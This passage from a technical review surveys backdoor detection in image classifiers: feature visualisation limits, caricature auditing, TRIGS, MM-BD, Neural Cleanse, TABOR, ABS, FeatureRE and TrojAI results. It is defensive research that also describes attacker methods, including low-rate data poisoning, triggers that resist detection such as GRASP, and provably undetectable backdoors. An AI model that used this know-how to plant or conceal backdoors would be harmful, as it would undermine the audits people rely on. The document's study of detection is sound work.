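| It is a weighted sum of one input, plus a constant | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes |

Convexity limits the values a function can take between two known points but doesn't determine them. A convex function that rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 must be between 0 and 0.5 at x = 0.5, so a guess of 0.25 there is off by at most 0.25.

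A limit on the rate of change helps only if it is strict. If a function must rise from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and its slope can never exceed 1, it must be a straight line. If its slope can be as high as 2, it can stay at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rise, or reach 1 by x = 0.5 and stay there. Ordinary classifiers probably change far too quickly to meet a strict enough limit, since input changes too small for a person to notice can alter their labels.

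The result for weighted sums differs from the two-pixel example in the section on GoogLeNet, which recovered a unit's weights exactly, because the image is constrained differently. Suppose that each pixel value must be between 0 and 1, and that two units compute 0.99x₁ + 0.01(1 − x₂) and 0.01x₁ + 0.99(1 − x₂). Both are least active for the image (0, 1) and most active for (1, 0), but for (1, 1) the first outputs 0.99 and the second 0.01. A limit on the image's length, as in the earlier example, would give the two units clearly different pictures. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that a regulariser can make prediction reliable in this simple case.

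### Weaker responses that the picture leaves out

In real networks, a unit's picture may therefore leave out its weaker second response. For example, the picture for a unit that responds strongly to frogs and moderately to smiley stickers could show only a frog, even if the optimisation works perfectly.

Other units, like CLIP's "Ghana" unit, respond to different things at different levels of activation. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) describes a channel near the end of a ResNet-50 that activates strongly on snow and skiing and more weakly on dog-like animals. Another channel responds mostly to birds, but the kind of bird changes with the level of activation.

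They also measured how much of a channel's influence on the network comes from the images that activate it most. They set one channel at a time to zero and recorded how much this changed the network's accuracy and its loss, the error measure used in training, on each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The table gives the share of the total change that came from the most activating photographs:

| Photographs included | All layers | Last group of layers |
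|---|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 photographs) | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Top 0.2% (100 photographs) | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Top 2% | 10.2% | 13.6% |
| Top 10% | 31.4% | 39.4% |
| Top 50% | 77.5% | 84.6% |

A photograph in the top 0.2% of a channel's activations matters almost eight times as much as an average one, but these photographs are so rare that nearly all of the channel's influence comes from weaker activations. Dataset examples have the same problem, since researchers usually look at only a handful.

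Oikarinen and Weng propose describing a unit as a weighted sum of up to ten concepts, such as w₁ × "dog" + w₂ × "pet", with the weights chosen to predict the unit's activation across its full range. This could describe a unit that responds to both skiing and dogs. It would not help find an unknown trigger unless the trigger was on the list of concepts and in some of the photographs.

A trigger can also produce a strong response. To make the network classify a photograph of a bus as a bullfrog, the smiley sticker has to raise the bullfrog logit above the bus logit, so the network must respond to the sticker quite strongly by the last layer. But an image full of ideal bullfrog features might raise the bullfrog logit even further, so the visualisation could still leave out the sticker.

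### From the worst case to the typical case

The theorems show that a unit with a misleading visualisation is always possible, but not how often training produces one. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their counterexamples are very simple functions, which training could plausibly produce. Estimating how often it does would require knowing much more about what kinds of function training on realistic data leads to, and they leave this as an open problem.

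Volunteers have used visualisations to predict activations better than chance. This is consistent with the theorems, because the volunteers happened to interpret the pictures correctly for the units in those studies. According to Geirhos and colleagues, there is currently no way to tell in advance whether the natural interpretation will be right for a given unit.

The theory suggests that simpler units should be easier to understand, and the team tested this on 84 GoogLeNet units that had scores from a human study. For each unit, they started from 20 photographs that activated it strongly and used gradient ascent to increase the activation further. If a unit behaved like a weighted sum, the gradient would keep pointing in the same direction. Units whose gradient turned less over the first few steps tended to have higher human scores (a correlation of −0.36 between turning and score). But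 a second measure, how far the whole path departed from a straight line, had practically no correlation with the scores (0.02). The team calls this very preliminary evidence.

Geirhos and colleagues advise using feature visualisation to explore a network rather than to confirm a conclusion, and always combining it with other methods, including dataset examples. This advice suits the search for a trigger fairly well. If a picture for "bullfrog" contains something like a smiley face, an inspector can paste smiley faces onto a hundred photographs and count how many the network labels "bullfrog". The result does not depend on whether the picture was reliable. There is no equally simple test when the picture contains nothing suspicious, and the inspector should not treat such a picture as evidence that the network is clean.

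### Prototype Generation

*Prototype Generation* (Tagade and Rumbelow, 2023) replied to the first version of *Don't trust your eyes*, which appeared the same year. It argues that the theorems apply equally to test sets, because two models can perform identically on a test set and still differ on some future input. People still use test sets despite this, and the paper presents feature visualisation as a useful complement to them. This is a reasonable defence of the method in general, but it is less reassuring about backdoors, which are a clear example of a difference that test sets miss.

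Their main reply was a method for making class pictures that the network processes more like photographs. It differs from the 2017 recipe in several ways:

1. The computer adjusts pixels directly instead of wave coefficients.
2. It first changes the random starting image until the network considers all classes about equally likely.
3. It then raises the class logit for 512 steps, with a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels.
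4. The random transformations are much larger, with scaling from 0.7 to 1.3, rotation by up to 180 degrees and shifts of up to half the image's width or height.

Tagade and Rumbelow chose these transformations from 125 combinations. They made a goldfish picture with each combination and kept the one whose picture produced activations most like those for photographs of goldfish.

They then tested the method on 11 random classes. For each class, they averaged the activations for 100 photographs and calculated the rank correlation of other images with this average. These are the means across all layers:

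| Image compared with the class average | ResNet-18 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Generated picture | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Photograph of the same class | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Photograph of another class | 0.41 | 0.40 |

The generated pictures were slightly closer to the class average than real photographs were. For three example classes on ResNet-18, the correlations were 0.53 to 0.61, compared with 0.22 to 0.33 for pictures made with the 2017 method. Their activations were also more typical in size, differing less in total from the class average than those of photographs did in 55 of 67 layers of ResNet-18 and 150 of 223 layers of GoogLeNet.

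This is good evidence that optimising an image does not have to produce the unnatural activations. However, matching an average is easier than matching individual photographs, which is the comparison Geirhos and colleagues made. If two photographs of a class produce activations of (4, 0) and (0, 4), the average is (2, 2). A picture that produces (2, 2) matches this average perfectly, while each photograph differs from it by a total of 4. The gaps between the three correlations are also small, and for most of the network they are very small.

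Tagade and Rumbelow also used the pictures to predict errors. ResNet-18's picture for "academic gown" contained a prominent face, while its picture for "mortarboard", the square graduation cap, contained a much weaker one. They predicted that the network would mistake a mortarboard for a gown if a face was also visible. Accuracy was 92.3% on mortarboards without faces and 70.5% on those with faces, and the average probability of "academic gown" rose from 0.05 to 0.25. The face in the gown picture was also light-skinned, and the network recognised gowns on lighter-skinned people more often, at 72.5% against 60%. With only about 50 photographs in each group, this difference could be due to chance. In the mortarboard test, however, a picture led to a correct prediction about an unintended association, which is close to what an inspector would hope for with a backdoor.

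*Prototype Generation* acknowledges that its method does not address deliberately altered networks. Like VITAL, the method favours natural activations, which could also make a trigger harder to find. It was entered in a 2024 contest to identify planted triggers, and *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) cautions that the method may be hard to use at scale when the target class has many natural features.

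### Later replies

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) describes a method that starts from a real photograph instead of noise. The computer maximises

a(τ(x)) − λ‖h(τ(x)) − h(τ(x₀))‖

where x₀ is the photograph, x the changing image, τ a random crop with some added noise, a the activation of the chosen unit and h the list of activations in an early layer. The penalty keeps the image close to the photograph in the early stages of processing. With λ at zero, the image drifts towards an ordinary visualisation, and with a very large λ it barely changes. In between, the activations for the images were more like those for photographs of the class than the photographs' activations were like each other's.

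Images that start as photographs and are penalised for departing from them have an obvious advantage in this comparison, but they can mislead in a new way. When the researchers raised the "school bus" logit for a photograph of an iguana, the image changed a lot, although the network had detected nothing like a school bus in the original. They therefore suggest displaying changes only where attribution indicates that the original image already activated the unit. This would be a mistake when searching for a trigger, because the original photograph does not contain the trigger.

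VITAL, from 2025, goes further by optimising pictures to produce activations like those of real images. Görgün and colleagues compared its pictures of five dog breeds with photographs, using the activations just before ResNet-50's class scores. In a two-dimensional map of these activations, the photographs formed a separate cluster for each breed. VITAL's pictures were near the centres of the right clusters, while those made with the 2017 method all fell on a single point far from any photograph. Because VITAL optimises for similar activations, this result is expected and is weak evidence that its pictures explain the network better.

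Zhou and colleagues, who introduced the EnergyDPS method in 2026, agree with much of the criticism. They argue that the highest-scoring image is often unlike nearly all of the images that score well. For example, if each of the 3,072 numbers in a random noise image comes from a bell curve centred on zero, the most probable image is all zeros, but practically every image drawn this way has a length of around 55. Maximising probability would return a blank picture that looks nothing like the noise.

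Because EnergyDPS samples a range of images instead of finding the single best one, it could in principle reveal a weaker second response. Suppose frogs activate a unit at 10 and smiley stickers at 7, and both are equally common in natural images. With the steering strength β set to 1, frogs would appear about 20 times as often as stickers. At 0.2, frogs would appear less than twice as often, although many of the images might show neither. Zhou and colleagues set the strength so that the images activated each feature about as much as the four photographs that activated it most, which would still favour the strongest response.

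## Comparing visualisations of normal and backdoored networks

A visualisation that misdescribes a unit could still help detect a backdoor if backdoored networks produce different pictures from normal ones. A computer can measure the difference, so nobody has to interpret the pictures. Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, tested this idea by comparing 12 normally trained reference models with 24 ResNet-50 networks that had known peculiarities, including six with backdoors.

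### Caricatures

One obstacle is that units in separately trained networks don't correspond. Channel 44 in one network may do the job of channel 210 in another, so comparing their pictures for channel 44 would be meaningless. Denain and Steinhardt avoided this with caricatures, which depend on a whole layer and start from an input that every network can process:

c(x) = argmax over x′ of f(x′) · f(x)

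Here x is the given input, x′ is the image being optimised, and f gives a layer's activations. Suppose a layer has three channels, whose activations for a photograph of a fox are (3, 1, 0). An image that produces (4, 0, 0) scores 12, one that produces (0, 4, 0) scores 4, and one that produces (0, 0, 4) scores 0. The optimisation therefore mostly strengthens whatever activates the first channel, and renumbering the channels would not affect the result.

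In *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015) devised the caricature after seeing the *Inceptionism* pictures. DeepDream raises the sum of squared activations, so its target shifts as the image changes, whereas a caricature's target stays fixed at the activations of the original. Mahendran and Vedaldi started the optimisation from the original photograph. When they caricatured a red fox, the earliest layers only made the colours stronger. A later layer emphasised round shapes, the last convolutional layer exaggerated the fox's head, and the final layers added more fox heads to the background.

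### The anomaly score

For each input, Denain and Steinhardt compared the suspect network's visualisation, v, with those of the reference models, v₁, v₂ and so on:

score = (average of d(v, vᵢ)) / (average of d(vᵢ, vⱼ))

The average in the denominator covers all pairs of reference models. Dividing by it matters because normal networks also differ from one another. The distance d is LPIPS, which measures how different two images look by comparing the activations they produce in another trained network.

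Suppose the pairwise distances between the caricatures of three reference models are 0.28, 0.30 and 0.32, which average 0.30. If the suspect's caricature is 0.36, 0.40 and 0.44 away from them, or 0.40 on average, its score is 0.40/0.30 = 1.33.

Denain and Steinhardt averaged the scores over 50 images and, for caricatures, over seven layers. They flagged a network only if it scored higher than every normal network. In the example, this rule would flag the suspect if the normal networks scored between 0.9 and 1.1, but not if even one of them scored 1.4. The rule should rarely raise a false alarm, because a thirteenth normal network added to a group of twelve would have about a 1 in 13 chance of scoring highest.

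### Which networks the caricatures flagged

| Peculiarity | Networks flagged by caricatures |
|---|---|
| Backdoor | 100% |
| Spurious cue, a pattern that accompanies a class in the training images | 25% |
| No training images of one class | 0% |
| Training images with blurred faces | 0% |

Caricatures flagged all six backdoored networks. Four attribution methods, tested with the same procedure, each flagged between one and four of them.

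The perfect score depends on combining layers. With caricatures from a single layer, the share of backdoored networks flagged ranged from 0% to 83%. The results also changed somewhat when Denain and Steinhardt used other versions of the distance measure.

The backdoors were also unusually easy to detect, as Denain and Steinhardt acknowledge. In half of the backdoored networks, the attacker had altered 30% to 50% of the training images. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, planted effective backdoors by altering only 0.1% of the images, which made detection much harder. One trigger-reconstruction method had reportedly detected 95% of backdoors when 5% of the images were altered, but it detected 54% at the lower rate. Nobody knows how well caricatures would do in such a test, but their results on subtler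 peculiarities are discouraging. They missed three quarters of the networks that had learned a spurious cue, which works much like a trigger.

### Picking out the inputs that set off a backdoor

Denain and Steinhardt also tested whether images that trigger the backdoor get higher anomaly scores than other images. They measured this with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen image that triggers the backdoor scores higher than a randomly chosen image that doesn't. An AUROC of 50% is no better than chance, and 100% is perfect separation.

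For example, suppose two images with the trigger have scores of 1.5 and 1.1, and two without it have scores of 1.2 and 0.9. The image with the trigger scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 75%. The experiment used 40 images of each kind, and Denain and Steinhardt treated any AUROC from 40% to 60% as chance.

The ranking of the methods now reversed. Caricatures were near chance in the earlier layers and reached 69% to 93% in the last layer tested, while attribution methods reached 94% to 100%. A backdoored network presumably relies on the sticker when it is present, so its attribution map differs from a normal network's. The map can differ without clearly marking the sticker. This may be why attribution did well here but poorly when Casper and colleagues tested whether it marked the trigger.

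The near-chance results show that, in the earlier layers, a backdoored network's caricatures were about as unusual for images without the trigger as for images with it. Much of the abnormality that made these networks detectable was therefore probably a general effect of training on altered data. An inspector could correctly conclude that a network was abnormal from caricatures that contained no trace of a smiley sticker.

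Attribution needs images that already contain the trigger, so its high scores are useful mainly to someone who monitors a deployed network and can examine inputs as they arrive.

### People as detectors

A person can also judge from pictures whether a network has a backdoor. In *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) showed adversarial examples for classifiers from the simplest round of TrojAI to 15 people with basic knowledge of machine learning, and asked them to judge whether each classifier had a backdoor.

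Adversarial alterations usually look like noise, so the team first made each classifier harder to fool. They made many copies of each input with different random noise, removed the noise with a separate denoising network, and took the classifier's most common answer. Changing that answer required larger, more visible alterations, which often contained patches of the trigger's colours.

With these pictures, participants judged 89% of classifiers correctly. A second group, shown alterations made without the extra noise and denoising, scored 68%. A third group, shown attribution maps of clean images, scored 52%. Each group had only five people, but the differences are large.

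Participants could also cut out a suspicious patch and paste it onto other images. The first group's patches changed the label as intended for 97% of images with backdoored classifiers and 6% with clean ones.

A patch that works can look nothing like the trigger. In one ImageNet classifier with five classes, a patch from the altered pictures worked on 89.2% of images, compared with 72.6% for the attacker's trigger, although the two looked very different. Another trigger was black and white, like the pandas that the network had to recognise. The altered pictures showed no obvious patch of colour, but patches cut from them still worked. In both cases, the team could prove that the network was vulnerable without learning what the attacker's trigger looked like.

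### TRIGS

In *TRIGS*, Hussein, Janakiraman and AbdAlmageed (2024) trained a ResNeXt-50, a convolutional classifier, to label networks as backdoored or normal from their visualisations. For each class, they generated one image that raises the network's logit for that class and another that lowers it, starting from noise and penalising the image's norm and total variation. A network with ten classes gives 20 images, which together form the signature that the classifier takes as input.

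With 1,000 classes, a signature would have 2,000 colour images. The team therefore also tried replacing the images with 11 statistics for each pixel position, such as the minimum and the median across images. They calculated these for the raising images, the lowering images and the two sets together, which gives 33 numbers per position regardless of the number of classes.

Lowering a logit can reveal a trigger because adding the trigger may be the easiest way to lower the logit of any class other than the target. In a network with ten classes, a bullfrog trigger could therefore appear in nine lowering images but only one raising image. The team showed a case in which the attacker had placed the trigger in the corners of the training images, and traces of it were clearly visible in the corners of the lowering images.

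The team tested the method on three collections of networks. This time, AUROC is the probability that a backdoored network gets a higher score than a normal one:

| Images used | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet (transformers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising only | 60% | 93% | 73% |
| Lowering only | 96% | 96% | 82% |
| Both | 95% | 98% | 94% |
| Statistics of both | 99% | 100% | 84% |

For CIFAR-10, detection using images optimised to raise a class's score was not much better than chance. This is a poor result for the most common way of visualising a class, although the team ran only 200 optimisation steps and used few of the methods for reducing noise. The tests on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes, used triggers that were not in the detector's training examples, so the detector had not simply memorised particular patterns.

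The ImageNet result may be harder to reproduce with networks trained independently. All 1,200 transformers began as copies of one trained network, and the team trained each for only one more pass through the data. A backdoor probably stands out more among networks this similar.

A detector with an AUROC of 94% still makes many errors. This one was 87% accurate on a test set in which half the networks had backdoors. If only 10 of 1,000 networks had a backdoor, and the detector's error rate were the same for both kinds of network, it would catch about nine of the 10 and wrongly flag about 129 normal networks.

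The most demanding requirement is the set of example networks. The detectors in the table each learned from 1,000 to 2,000 networks, half of them deliberately backdoored. In further tests on Tiny ImageNet, 250 examples were usually almost as good as 1,000, but 100 were noticeably worse. The example networks were still useful when trained on as little as 6% of the images, provided they had the same architecture as the suspect network. With a different architecture, the AUROC was roughly 80% to 90%.

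Someone with this many examples may not need visualisations. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) describes a detector that classifies networks directly from their weights.

### Comparing the classes of a single network

Another approach is to compare the classes within the suspect network, which requires no other networks. For each class c, *MM-BD* (2022) searches for the image with the largest margin:

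m(c) = max over x of [g_c(x) − the largest other logit]

where g_c(x) is the logit of class c. Training on images with the trigger tends to raise the target class's logit and lower the others, so its largest margin should be abnormally high. This is close to making a visualisation of each class and then looking only at how well the optimisation succeeded. When Hussein and colleagues tested it, the AUROC was 90% on CIFAR-10 and 100% on Tiny ImageNet, but only 59% on their ImageNet transformers.

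Yang and colleagues explain how a normal class can hide the target class, using a simplified detector that uses the logit instead of the margin. Suppose a network's input has three features: frog skin, zebra stripes and a smiley sticker. The bullfrog logit has weights (2, 0, 1.5) and the zebra logit has weights (0, 3, 0). If the input's length is at most 1, the largest possible bullfrog logit is √(2² + 1.5²) = 2.5 and the largest zebra logit is 3, so the detector would flag zebra instead of bullfrog, the target class.

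To fix this, they penalise images whose activations in the last convolutional layer resemble those of ordinary examples of the class. In the example, removing frog skin from the bullfrog search leaves a logit of 1.5, and removing stripes from the zebra search leaves a logit of 0. The method requires a few clean photographs, and the team used ten per class.

They tested both versions on CIFAR-10, with ten networks for each attack and five runs per network. A detection counted only if the method also named the right target class:

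| Type of network | *MM-BD* | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Patch trigger that works on all classes | 82% | 92% |
| Patch trigger that works on one class | 66% | 96% |
| The same, with some correctly labelled trigger images added | 40% | 70% |
| Nearly invisible change to the whole image | 0% | 36% |
| Normal network, correctly passed | 86% | 96% |

In the third row, the attacker also put the trigger on images of other classes and left their labels unchanged, which taught the network to ignore the trigger on those classes. This made the backdoor harder to detect with almost every method the team tried.

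An inspector who knows the target class knows which logit to investigate, but not what the trigger is. For example, the detector in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) feeds random activations into the last part of the network and checks for a class with unusually high average confidence, without creating an image.

In *DORA*, Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022) compare units instead of classes. They make visualisations for each unit in a layer and measure how strongly these images activate the other units. A unit that responds very differently from the rest is an outlier, and in popular vision models such units often detected unwanted patterns such as watermarks. An inspector could look at the visualisations for a few outliers instead of thousands of units. However, a trigger that the network recognises through several ordinary units together might produce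 no outlier.

Later large-scale evaluations offer little evidence on whether visualisations are useful for this work. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) ran 12 attacks against 16 defences and included feature visualisation in its software, but did not list it among the tools for its eight main analyses. Reese and colleagues judged trigger reconstruction arguably the most successful approach in the TrojAI programme, especially for larger networks, although it needs a lot of computation.

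## Neural Cleanse and its successors: reconstructing a trigger by optimisation

Trigger reconstruction uses the same gradients as feature visualisation. Ordinary feature visualisation of the class "bullfrog" searches for the image that raises the bullfrog logit most, and that image may well show a bullfrog. Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2019, instead searches for the smallest change that makes a network label any photograph "bullfrog". Most later reconstruction methods build on it.

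### The smallest change that works on every image

The computer looks for a pattern p and a mask m. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how far the pattern replaces the original image x:

altered image = (1 − m)x + mp

If a pixel has the value 0.2, the pattern has 1.0 there and the mask has 0.5, the new value is 0.6. For each class t, the computer then minimises

L(f((1 − m)x + mp), t) + λ|m|

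averaged over a set of clean images. Here f gives the network's class probabilities, and L is the negative logarithm of the probability of class t, which is 0.69 at a probability of 50% and 0.01 at 99%. |m| is the sum of the mask values. The computer adjusts λ during the search so that the pattern moves more than 99% of the images into class t.

Class visualisation optimises a whole image, usually starting from noise, and penalises noisy patterns. Neural Cleanse optimises a single pattern that has to work on many real photographs, so the pattern must outweigh the objects already in them, such as buses or cats. Its penalty measures how much of the image the pattern replaces.

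For images of 32 × 32 pixels, a 4 × 4 smiley sticker has a mask size of 16. A bullfrog large enough to override the evidence for a bus in the image might need 20 × 20 pixels, giving a mask size of 400. Faint noise over the whole image, with a mask value of 0.1 everywhere, has a mask size of about 102. The search therefore favours the sticker, even if the bullfrog would raise the logit further. This helps separate a planted association from an ordinary one, but only if the trigger is small. The search also requires clean images, which feature visualisation does not.

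### Comparing the masks of all classes

A working pattern exists for practically every class, so finding one proves nothing. Wang and colleagues repeat the search for each class and check whether one mask is abnormally small. For example, a network with ten classes might give these mask sizes:

20, 92, 95, 98, 100, 101, 103, 105, 108, 110

The median is 100.5. The distances from the median, in order of size, are 0.5, 0.5, 2.5, 2.5, 4.5, 5.5, 7.5, 8.5, 9.5 and 80.5, and their median is 5.0. This number is the median absolute deviation. The anomaly index of the smallest mask is

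80.5 / (1.4826 × 5.0) ≈ 10.9

The threshold is 2, so the test flags this class as the target of a backdoor. The next smallest mask, 92, has an index of only 1.1.

The factor 1.4826 makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations when the sizes follow a bell curve. Using the mean and standard deviation instead would give the smallest mask an index of only 2.9, because that outlier shifts the mean and inflates the standard deviation.

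### The original results

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks. They made four by adding a white square, covering roughly 1% of the image, to some of the training images. The other two were face recognisers from an earlier attack, whose triggers were designed to strongly activate chosen internal neurons. All six had an anomaly index above 3, while the normal versions stayed below 2.

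| Network | Classes | Size of planted trigger | Size of reconstructed mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 16 | 12 |
| German traffic signs | 43 | 16 | 15 |
| Faces from YouTube | 1,283 | 25 | 23 |
| Faces of public figures | 65 | 576 | 171 |
| Earlier attack, square | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311 |
| Earlier attack, watermark | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574 |

In the networks with white squares, the reconstructed pattern appeared in the right place and looked roughly like the planted one, though some pixels were missing or had the wrong colour. In the two networks from the earlier attack, it appeared elsewhere and looked different, so an inspector would have learned that they had a backdoor and which class it targeted, but not what the trigger was.

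Even so, the patterns seem to have exploited the planted backdoors. They activated the same internal neurons as the real triggers, although more weakly. Wang and colleagues retrained each network briefly on images that contained the reconstructed pattern but had correct labels. This cut the real trigger's success rate to 6.7% or less. Retraining on clean images alone left it above 93% in the four networks with white-square triggers.

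The test also flagged 23 normal classes in the YouTube network. If the mask sizes of normal classes follow a bell curve, about 2.3% will fall below the threshold by chance, or about 29 of 1,283 classes. Checking every class took 5.2 hours. Abandoning unpromising classes early reduced the time to 1.3 hours.

### Where the test fails

Wang and colleagues found that the test failed on traffic signs once the trigger was larger than 14 × 14 pixels in a 32 × 32 image, because its mask was no longer unusually small. The test also became unreliable when more than eight of the 43 classes had backdoors, because small masks were no longer rare. When nine triggers shared one target class, each run found only one.

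A trigger that works only on stop signs is even harder to find, because a search over all images optimises for a pattern that works on every image. Searching each pair of original and target classes separately solves this, but it takes 1,806 searches instead of 43 for the traffic signs.

Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, found failures that occur without any special effort by the attacker. With only two classes, both masks are equally far from the median, so the index is always 1/1.4826, or about 0.67, and the test never flags anything.

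Qiu and colleagues also tried four larger networks, each trained on CIFAR-10 and on traffic signs, with a small patch as the trigger. The test separated the normal network from the backdoored one in only one of the eight combinations. It flagged both networks in two combinations and neither in five. The patterns tended to get worse as the networks got deeper. Despite this, they considered Neural Cleanse the most robust of the three detectors they examined.

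### TABOR: penalties for implausible patterns

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *TABOR*, looked at the wrong patterns that Neural Cleanse produced on traffic signs. Some were very large or consisted of scattered pixels. Others covered the sign itself, which can change the label without any backdoor. Even correct patterns often extended well beyond the real trigger. TABOR adds four penalties to the search:

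| Penalty | What it discourages |
|---|---|
| Size of the mask, and of any pattern outside it | Very large patterns |
| Differences between neighbouring values | Scattered pixels |
| Errors on the image after removing the masked area | Patterns that hide the main object |
| Failure to produce the target class from the pattern alone | Pixels that contribute nothing |

The last penalty brings the method closer to ordinary feature visualisation, because the pattern has to produce the target class without an underlying photograph.

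TABOR also replaces mask size in the outlier test with a broader score:

A = log(size) + log(roughness) − log(a₁) − log(a₂) − log(a₃)

Size and roughness are fractions between 0 and 1. The accuracy a₁ is the share of images that the pattern moves to the target class, a₂ is the share that the network classifies correctly after the masked area is removed, and a₃ measures how well the pattern works alone. A lower score makes a pattern more suspicious. A compact pattern with a size of 0.02, a roughness of 0.01 and perfect accuracies scores −8.5, while a pattern with a size of 0.2, a roughness of 0.1 and accuracies of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6 scores −2.6.

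Guo and colleagues compared Neural Cleanse and TABOR on squares and Firefox logos of different sizes in the corners of images. They report that Neural Cleanse often missed the backdoor, while TABOR did much better. Neural Cleanse missed some white squares on traffic signs, even though Wang and colleagues had used it to detect larger ones on the same kind of image. Its results therefore seem to depend heavily on how researchers train the networks and run the search.

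They also measured how much of each reconstructed mask overlapped the real trigger (precision) and how much of the real trigger it covered (recall). For a 6 × 6 square in the bottom right corner of traffic signs, precision rose from 19% with Neural Cleanse to 87% with TABOR, and recall from 75% to 97%. The logos were much harder to reconstruct, and on ImageNet photographs TABOR's masks never covered more than 27% of a logo. Neither measure includes colour, so a person might not recognise a reconstructed trigger even if it scored perfectly. Casper and colleagues later tested with volunteers whether people could recognise reconstructed triggers.

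TABOR's assumptions limit it as well. Guo and colleagues considered only simple shapes in the corners, and the penalty for hiding the main object would make it harder to recover a sticker that an attacker had placed in the middle of the picture.

### ABS: stimulating one neuron at a time

In *ABS*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) start by testing individual neurons. They run a clean image through the network, set one neuron's activation to a series of levels, and record how the class scores change. A neuron is suspicious if it can strongly raise one class's score whatever the image shows.

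Suppose a photograph of a bus gives a bus logit of 9 and a bullfrog logit of 1. Raising one neuron's activation from 0 to 20 increases the bullfrog logit to 14, and the same happens with photographs of cats and pizzas. This neuron might detect the smiley sticker or frog skin, so the method then searches for an input pattern that activates the neuron and could serve as a trigger.

This is close to visualising a single unit, except that the stimulation test has already picked the unit from thousands. The version of *ABS* that competed in TrojAI also raises the target class's logit during the search, which combines the unit and class objectives.

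Liu and colleagues reported that ABS had detection rates above 90% in most cases, with only one clean image per class. ABS assumes that one neuron, or a few, can set off the backdoor, and this is its weak point. Qiu and colleagues found that it failed on a backdoor with a success rate of nearly 100% after the attacker had altered 11% of the training data. They concluded that the assumption rarely holds.

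### Triggers that change the whole image

A mask and a fixed pattern describe a sticker well, but not a trigger that warps the image or changes its style, because the pixels that such a trigger changes depend on the image. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) therefore apply the mask to a layer's activations instead. Their method, FeatureRE, relies on the observation that such a trigger produces similar activations in certain neurons, whatever the image contains.

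FeatureRE trains a small network to alter images. The altered images must resemble the originals and produce nearly constant activations in the inspected network's neurons selected by a mask. FeatureRE adjusts the mask at the same time, so that inserting those activations while the inspected network processes other images makes it predict the target class. Across four datasets and seven kinds of attack, FeatureRE correctly classified an average of 93% of networks as clean or backdoored. An inspector can compare photographs before and after the alteration, although a subtle warp may be hard to recognise or describe.

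### Results from TrojAI

TrojAI gave these ideas a more independent test, because the organisers kept the test networks hidden from the competing teams. According to Reese and colleagues, trigger reconstruction performed acceptably in more than half of the rounds. The table gives the AUROC for each team that used this approach:

| Round | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 91% |
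| Image classification, August 2020 | 91%, 88%, 71% |
| Image classification, December 2020 | 92%, 91%, 65% |
| Image classification, February 2021 | 93%, 90%, 61% |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 86% |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 96% |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 93% |

The best teams were consistent, but the gap between teams in the same round was large. The scores measure only detection, so a team could do well with patterns that looked nothing like the triggers.

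Some of the successful methods also relied on example networks. TopoTrigger penalises patterns made of disconnected pieces and encourages several different candidates, much like the diversity term in feature visualisation. A classifier trained on networks known to be normal or backdoored then assesses the candidates. Its accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of example networks.

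Running time was a serious obstacle. In one object-detection round, teams had ten minutes per network, but methods such as Neural Cleanse and ABS needed 50 hours on average. ODSCAN reduced this to a few hundred seconds by concentrating on the most promising classes and image regions. Reese and colleagues note that reconstruction needs careful tuning and works poorly when several triggers share a target class or when a trigger resembles ordinary image content.

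An attacker can also design a backdoor to resist this search. Gradient-based reconstruction works partly because the triggers in many backdoored networks tolerate small changes, so an almost correct pattern still has some effect, and the search can use the gradient to improve the pattern. A TrojAI team developed an attack, GRASP, that defeats this kind of search by changing how the network responds to patterns close to the trigger. Cryptographers have proved that, under standard assumptions, an attacker can plant some backdoors that no efficient test can detect.

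### Natural trojans

Reese and colleagues call the exploitable shortcuts that networks learn in normal training "natural trojans". A small patch of antlers might make a network label many animals "deer", although nobody planted this association. Trigger reconstruction finds such a patch for the same reason it finds a planted sticker, so false alarms are hard to avoid.

In object detection, patches optimised against a network with no backdoor can succeed on more than half of images. Reconstructions of planted triggers often succeed on only 50% to 70%, so the success rate alone may not distinguish the two.

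One TrojAI team addressed this with Ex-Ray, which compares a reconstructed pattern with the ordinary differences between two classes. For horses and deer, for example, it looks for the smallest set of neurons whose activations can be swapped to exchange the two labels. It then finds the neurons that account for the pattern's effect on horses. If the two sets largely overlap, as they might for antlers, Ex-Ray treats the pattern as natural. A smiley sticker should work through different neurons. Adding this check improved the overall accuracy of ABS by 17–41% and that of Neural Cleanse by 25%. However, if an attacker chose antlers as the trigger for "deer", Ex-Ray might treat the trigger as natural.

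Whether a natural trojan counts as a false alarm depends on the inspector's purpose. Guo and colleagues exclude natural trojans because they want to detect tampering, and they argue that natural triggers tend to work less reliably in the real world. For someone deciding whether a network is safe to use, an exploitable shortcut matters whether or not someone planted it. Reese and colleagues suggest that the same methods can help find and fix flaws in normal networks.

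### From a raw pattern to a pair of sunglasses

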